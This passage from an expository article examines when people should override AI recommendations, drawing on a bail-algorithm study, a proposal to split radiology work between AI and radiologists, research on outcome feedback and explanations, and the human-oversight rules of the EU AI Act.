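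The selective labels problem makes it impossible to calculate q directly from these records. Even where the outcome is known, q can overstate the judge's skill. The reported rates imply that about 29% of the people whom judges released against the algorithm's advice went on to misbehave, so the advice to detain was "wrong" for the other 71%. But most defendants behave, and a judge who released every high-risk defendant without reading their files might have a similar record.

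The researchers therefore held the release rate constant. For a judge who released 83% of defendants, they asked how many people would have misbehaved if the court had instead released the 83% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does will match it on this test, even if the judge prefers to release more of them, so a judge can do worse only by choosing the wrong people to release.

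The researchers estimated the algorithm's results from differences in judges' leniency, as the New York study did. The court assigned cases to judges roughly at random within each shift. For each risk score, the researchers fitted a line through the judges' results for everyone at or below that score, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%.

At the same release rates, the judges' choices led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and the other 90% did worse. The standard error on those shares is about 6 points, so the share of judges whose overrides helped could range from almost none to about a fifth.

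These figures also give a rough value for q. The algorithm recommended releasing about 84% of defendants and the judges released 83%, which is close enough to treat as equal. In every 100 cases, an extra 2.4 points of misconduct among the 83 people released means about 2 more people who misbehave. Since the number in jail stays the same, about 2 more people who would have behaved are jailed. That makes about 4 extra errors from 18 overrides, so 1 − 2q is about 0.22 and q is about 0.39. The judges' overrides corrected many mistakes but introduced more than they corrected.

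Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than someone choosing at random, but this finding is much shakier. It relies on an estimate that 14.7% of defendants would misbehave if the court released everyone, compared with 15.9% of those the judges released. Taken literally, these numbers imply that only about 9% of those jailed would have misbehaved, so the judges were jailing the safer defendants. But the margin of error on that 9% is roughly 12 points either way.

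The comparison with the algorithm holds up better. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate, and made the assumptions most favourable to judges about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. A better algorithm in the city would explain the contrast with Dane County, where the judge imposed less needless bail than the Public Safety Assessment would have. The city had built its tool on local cases, and the tool predicted almost as well as a modern machine-learning model.

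### What the better judges noticed

Individual judges' records were too noisy for the researchers to say with confidence who beat the algorithm, so they counted a judge as "high-skill" if they estimated more than a 10% chance that the judge had beaten it. This generous definition makes the comparison between better and weaker judges only suggestive.

The better judges overrode at least as often as their colleagues and treated the facts behind the risk score in much the same way, but they used all the other information differently. Judges in this court usually decided before the hearing, from a report detailing the charges and the defendant's circumstances. Weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number, although this was a weak predictor of their behavior. They were also more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, which did predict misconduct.

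In the researchers' survey, the better judges said they considered mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to produce smaller racial gaps among defendants who were equally likely to misbehave, so there was no sign of a trade-off between fairness and accuracy in this court.

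Weaker judges also seemed to overreact to shocking cases. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges showed no such fall, although the difference between the two groups narrowly misses statistical significance.

Better prediction may not be the whole explanation. The better judges set money bail less often and were more likely to order supervision (by 12.8 percentage points) or drug and alcohol conditions (by 9.3 points). If supervision and treatment kept people out of trouble, these judges may have had better results because they ordered them, not because they were better at choosing whom to release. A court would lose that benefit if it let an algorithm that only recommends release or detention decide alone.

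A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the algorithm would have trouble identifying them. The judges averaged only about 600 cases each, which was too few to grade them individually, and years of experience did not predict skill. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group, but the researchers tested several characteristics on 62 judges, so one such result could easily be luck.

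### Separate roles for people and AI

Instead of teaching people when to override, an institution can arrange the work so that they rarely have to. Pranav Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol proposed this for radiology in an editorial that RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) summarises. They describe three arrangements:

- **AI first.** The AI does the opening part of the job, such as gathering the relevant history from a patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
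- **Doctor first.** The radiologist makes the diagnosis, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- **Case allocation.** The AI handles some cases by itself, radiologists handle others, and the two work together on the rest.

In the first two, each side does a different part of the job, so the radiologist doesn't have to weigh a second opinion based on the same image. An AI-written history can still mislead a radiologist by leaving something out. Only case allocation involves delegation in the full sense, and it can produce better results than either side alone without anyone taking advice. For example:

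| | Share of cases | AI's error rate | Radiologist's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scans | 60% | 2% | 5% |
| Difficult scans | 40% | 30% | 20% |

The AI alone would be wrong in 13.2% of cases and the radiologist in 11%. If the AI takes the clear scans and the radiologist takes the difficult ones, the error rate falls to 9.2%. The calculation for airspace opacity in the X-ray experiment used the same principle and divided most of the cases between radiologists and the AI.

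The hospital needs to know beforehand which scans to delegate to the AI and which to leave to radiologists. If the AI sorts the cases itself, nobody will review its most confident mistakes. Radiologists may also behave differently when every case that reaches them is hard.

Evidence for separating roles is limited. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain (g = 0.22) could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the work was associated with better results than people alone achieved, and better results than either people or AI alone, whichever did better. But researchers may divide the work mainly in tasks that suit it. Rajpurkar and Topol themselves call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, workload and patient outcomes.

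### Objections to delegation

People often object that nobody is accountable when a machine decides. That is a good reason to name a responsible person in advance and let people challenge the result, but a weaker reason to prefer advice, because advice can blur responsibility too. Kentucky's recommendations, for example, seem to have made lenient bail less risky for judges, as Albright argues. When a hospital openly delegates clear scans to an AI, people can at least question the hospital's decision to do so.

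The objection that people disagree about goals is stronger. The override formula works only if everyone agrees on what counts as a wrong recommendation. That was a reasonable assumption in the bail study, but Angelova and colleagues point out that their method would be hard to apply to sentencing, where judges have other legitimate aims. Many of the Virginia judges who spared young offenders with high risk scores were probably not making predictions at all. Delegating those sentences would have settled a moral question by default, in favour of whatever the model's designers chose to predict. Reading a scan for a blood clot raises far fewer moral questions.

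Delegation also makes it harder for people to escape errors that institutions share because they use the same model. Recruiters who sometimes override a widely used model for poor reasons make hiring less accurate on average, but they give applicants it misjudges another chance. An institution could get some of the same protection with less loss of accuracy by sending a small random sample of cases to people who work without the AI. It could also use the sample to compare the AI with unaided staff and to observe some outcomes it would miss if the AI decided every case.

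Finally, people may lose skills they no longer use. The Polish colonoscopy study makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that their estimates don't show how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. The danger is probably greatest for trainees, who learn on the easy cases that a hospital would delegate first. Under Rajpurkar and Topol's proposal, a trauma centre could let the AI take the lead on chest X-rays overnight but put the doctor first when teaching residents.

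### Feedback, explanations and deciding first

An institution that keeps a person in charge can try to help that person use advice better. Outcome feedback, which means telling people the right answer after each case, is one of the more promising methods. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 gave any participants such feedback. In a typical experiment, people judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no way to find out whether the AI had been right.

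The researchers then compared results with and without feedback. The table again measures people with AI against the better of the two alone.

| | Effect (g) | Margin of error | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 | 272 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 | 98 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |

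The overall difference between studies with and without feedback was 0.34, with a margin of error that just includes zero. Among studies where the AI explained its answers, the difference was 0.60. Berger and colleagues argue that an explanation helps mainly when people can learn from experience whether to believe it. Without feedback, people may find a fluent explanation equally persuasive whether the answer is right or wrong.

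This hypothesis is good, but the evidence for it is thin. None of the 74 papers randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks. The most encouraging figure comes from only 24 results, and its margin of error includes zero. In three studies with data on each case, participants learned to side with a better AI over time, but only when the task gave them useful clues about when the AI was right.

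Feedback would also be harder to provide in many institutions than in a laboratory. Bail judges could get it only for the defendants they release, so they might learn to detain more people without learning whom to detain. The weaker judges' reaction to shocking arrests shows how poorly people can learn from a single vivid outcome.

Explanations alone have a mixed record. The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. The 2026 update found that generative AI improved people's performance more, compared with working unaided, when it gave explanations. Both findings could be true if explanations mostly lead people to follow the AI more often. When the AI is more accurate than they are, following it more often would bring them closer to its accuracy without helping them catch its mistakes.

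The 2024 analysis did not test asking people to decide before they see the advice, so there is no comparable pooled estimate for it. The experiments behind the hybrid confirmation tree suggest that deciding first does not stop people from sticking to their own answers, though recording the first answer lets an institution check what the advice changed. Remedies aimed at the person's own prejudice have less support. Taking an implicit association test before screening CVs did not reliably protect against a biased recommender.

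### Rules that require human review

Many laws don't let institutions choose between advice and delegation. The most prominent is the European Union's AI Act, whose oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, public benefits and the courts. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the law names explicitly.

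Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to decide every case. Its strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The EU's data protection law also restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

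These oversight duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing from October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in listed areas such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

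Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such policies wrongly assume people can do the oversight they are assigned. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world and concluded that most research shows people can't do it reliably. He also thinks the policies make bad algorithms easier to adopt, because an agency can buy a faulty tool, point to the official who is supposed to catch its errors, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

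Green does not want to hand the decisions to algorithms instead. Under his proposal, an agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, with evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved that justification.

The override formula supports part of his criticism. A right to override lets officials change the AI's decisions but doesn't ensure that they change the right ones. The warning in Article 14 also covers only relying on AI too much, although the Danish doctors and the bail judges lost accuracy by relying on it too little. An official who follows the warning could override a good model more often and make more mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, add that the law puts most of the burden on developers, although the design of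 the work and its setting also cause automation bias. A clerk with two minutes per case may know about automation bias and still accept whatever the AI recommends.

However, Green's "reliably" is a high standard, and human oversight can be worth having without meeting it. In experiments where people were better at the task than the AI, people using AI beat both people alone and AI alone. Child protection staff in Allegheny County were also less likely to follow scores that a technical fault had corrupted. Average accuracy measures only part of what oversight is for. Someone who overrides 1% of cases with a q of 0.3 raises the error rate by 0.4 percentage points, but may be well worth keeping if they also notice when the system starts scoring everyone wrongly. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the AI Act, similarly accepts that oversight is a necessary safeguard but doubts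 the law's assumptions about human judgment.

Green's alternative also has practical problems. Good evidence about oversight can take years to collect. Dane County adopted its bail tool four years before the trial's final report came out. A strict rule would have kept the tool out of use during those years. That might have been right in this case, but the same rule would also delay tools that work. Public approval can't replace the evidence, because voters can't see an algorithm's error rate any better than officials can.

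Regulators could ask for more than a right to override the AI but less than a full trial before adoption. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that "effective" oversight is hard to define. For decisions with known outcomes, such as diagnoses that a later test confirms, q could serve as a partial definition. The institution would log each override and check how often the AI had been wrong. For bail or hiring, the institution would need random assignment or an audit sample, because many outcomes are never observed. Most of the European standards are still unwritten, so there is time to include such a test before the rules apply.
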